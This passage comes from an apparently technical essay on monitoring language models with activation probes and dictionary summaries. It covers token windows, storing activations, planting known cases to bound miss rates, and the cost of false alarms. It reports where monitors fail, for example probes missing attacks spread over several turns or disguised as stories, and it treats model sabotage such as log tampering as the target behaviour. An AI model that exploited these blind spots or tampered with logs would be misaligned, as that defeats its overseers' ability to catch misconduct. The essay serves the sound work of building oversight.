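Averaging made the probe almost unable to detect a short attack in a long prompt. Taking the highest scores fixed that but caused many false alarms, because a long prompt contains so many harmless tokens that one is likely to score high by chance. If one harmless token in a million exceeds the threshold, a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59 per cent chance of triggering the alarm. The ten-token window works better because a single odd token seldom raises the window's average above the threshold, while a real attack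 usually spans several tokens. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had introduced this kind of window for activation probes, using Llama 3.3 70B.

Training directly on long prompts also lowered the share of long attacks missed, to 1.3 per cent, but cost 22 times as much. Using a second language model to read the prompt can still miss attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6 per cent of the long attacks, and the smaller Flash Lite missed 55 per cent.

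Kramár and colleagues then combined the two, so that the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. With 8 per cent of prompts passed to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either did alone, although the margins of error overlap. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* similarly pairs monitors that use little compute with ones that use more. An overseer could also run a probe on every token to choose which ones an NLA should describe.

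Google has deployed probes in Gemini based on this work, which makes it some of the best evidence that reading every token is practical. The work addresses behaviour that is rare within an input, but only when a developer can supply labelled examples. It studies users' requests, and a model's own brief decision may produce a weaker signal. The probe with the ten-token window still missed 26 per cent of attacks that emerged over several turns and 42 per cent of attacks that another model had disguised as part of a story.

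### Keeping what the summary leaves out

Keeping the activations lets an overseer apply a new probe or a better dictionary to them later. If someone discovers next year that a model has been tampering with logs, for example, the overseer can use these tools to look for earlier cases. With only the summaries, the overseer could search only in the terms those summaries use.

Storing every activation in full takes a lot of space. At two bytes per number, an activation with 5,000 numbers takes up 10,000 bytes. A conversation of 1,000 tokens takes up 10 megabytes for a single layer, and a million such conversations a day take up 10 terabytes. The random projection from the theory section, with 780 numbers per token, would cut this by a factor of about six.

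Keeping the text and the exact version of the model is usually cheaper than storing activations. Activations depend only on the tokens and the weights, apart from small rounding differences, so a developer can recover them by running the model over an old transcript. To do this, the developer must keep old versions of the model, including those used only internally, and record everything the model saw, such as hidden instructions and tool results. Either approach can help with all four kinds of rarity, because neither averages anything away. Neither flags a problem by itself, and nobody seems to have tested how many missed cases a second reading would find.

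An overseer who can name a behaviour in advance can run a probe for it on the raw activations alongside the summary. If the probe raises an alarm that reviewers confirm, and the summary shows no sign of the behaviour, that is direct evidence that the summary lost information. For example, if reviewers confirm 50 of the probe's alarms and the summary showed nothing in 20 of them, the summary missed 40 per cent of the cases the probe found. Its miss rate over all cases could be higher, since some may have been missed by both.

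The detection studies support using probes this way, but the comparison is fair only if the probe and the summary cover the same tokens. If the summary covers the whole transcript and the probe covers only the last token, any difference between their results would reflect the choice of tokens more than the summary itself.

A monitoring pipeline should record the residual separately. An overseer can then list the tokens with the largest residuals each week, compare them with other tokens of the same type, and add the unexplained ones to the summary's training data. This is most useful for strong features that are absent from the training text. It will miss faint features and anomalies that the dictionary happens to rebuild well, because neither leaves a large residual. Muhamed and colleagues add that a large residual doesn't identify the rare feature that caused it. They suggest labelling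 in advance the dictionary entries that respond to rare concepts of interest, and investigating when one activates strongly. This identifies the concept, but only if the dictionary has an entry for it.

Keeping the residual also makes experiments cleaner. If researchers edit an entry and rebuild the activation without the residual, as Borobia and colleagues did, the reconstruction error can swamp the effect of the edit. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change:

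h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where D holds the dictionary's directions, z is the original list of entries and z′ is the edited one. Everything the SAE failed to capture then stays in place.

### Planting known cases

None of these records shows how often every monitor misses a case. A developer can estimate this by putting known cases into the stream of transcripts and counting how many the overseer catches.

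Suppose a developer plants 300 cases and the overseer catches all of them. If the true miss rate were m, the chance of this result would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

so the 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is about 1 per cent. Getting the bound down to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 cases without a miss. With three misses among 300 cases, the bound is about 2.6 per cent.

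In the Gemini experiment, the probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14 per cent of short attacks, and a developer who tested it only on those might have thought it adequate. Planting attacks in long prompts showed that it missed nearly all of those. The test set seems to have had 231 cases, since nearly all the reported miss rates correspond to whole numbers out of 231. Even a probe that missed none of them could have a true miss rate of up to 1.3 per cent.

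The bound applies only to cases like the planted ones, and only if the planted cases are independent of each other. Suppose the 300 cases are ten scenarios, each reworded 30 times, and the overseer catches either all versions of a scenario or none. The developer then has ten independent pieces of evidence instead of 300, and the upper bound rises to 26 per cent.

The planted cases also have to be rare in the summary's training data. If similar cases are common there, the summary may have an entry for them that it would lack for a real one-in-a-million behaviour. A developer should keep such cases out of that data or, better, train several summaries on data that contains the behaviour at different frequencies, such as 1 token in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The results would show roughly how rare the behaviour can be before the summary stops reporting it. The test should also cover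 the whole pipeline, because a description that mentions sabotage shouldn't count as a detection if the overseer would never have sampled that token.

Developers have several ways to make planted cases, and each leaves something untested. They can write a transcript in which the model sabotages a tool, but the model's activations while processing it may differ from those when it decides to sabotage a tool itself. A model organism, which is trained to misbehave, does make that decision itself, but the training may leave traces that natural misbehaviour would not. Developers can also add a concept's direction to the activations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with awareness of being tested, to check whether the summary can include that concept. However, developers have to know the direction first, and may add it more strongly than it would ever occur naturally.

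### The cost of false alarms

A monitor with few misses can still be useless if it raises too many false alarms. Suppose 10 transcripts out of 10 million are bad, and a monitor catches 90 per cent of the bad transcripts while flagging 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 9 bad transcripts and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about 1 flag in 1,100 is correct. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take over 800 hours.

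Current probes are less selective than this. The ten-token probe from the Gemini work flagged 0.7 per cent of short, ordinary prompts, which would mean 70,000 false alarms in 10 million. Kramár and colleagues set its threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That is reasonable for a system that has to act on its alarms immediately. An overseer looking for ten cases of sabotage might prefer a lower threshold, even if it means more prompts to review.

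The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million for half of the flags to be real. Confirming such a rate would take 3 million harmless transcripts without a single false alarm. A second check is more practical. If it catches 90 per cent of the bad transcripts that reach it and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, about 108 transcripts remain, of which about 8 are bad. This assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If both read the same summary, a behaviour missing from the summary is likely to escape both, so the second check should use something else, such as the raw activations or the transcript.

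The 90 per cent rate also has to apply to the whole pipeline. If the monitor reads 50 random tokens from each transcript and has a 22 per cent chance of including a relevant one, then a detector that catches 90 per cent of the cases that reach it will catch only about 20 per cent overall, or 2 of the 10. The number of false alarms might not fall at all.

Narrowing the search helps more than most improvements to the detector. For example, only some agents have permission to change logging tools. If agents have that permission in 100,000 of the 10 million transcripts, and those include all ten bad cases, the original monitor will produce its 9 hits among about 109 flags, which one person could review in a day or two. This narrower search will miss any other kind of sabotage, so the overseer should still spend part of the reviewing time on a random sample of the other transcripts.
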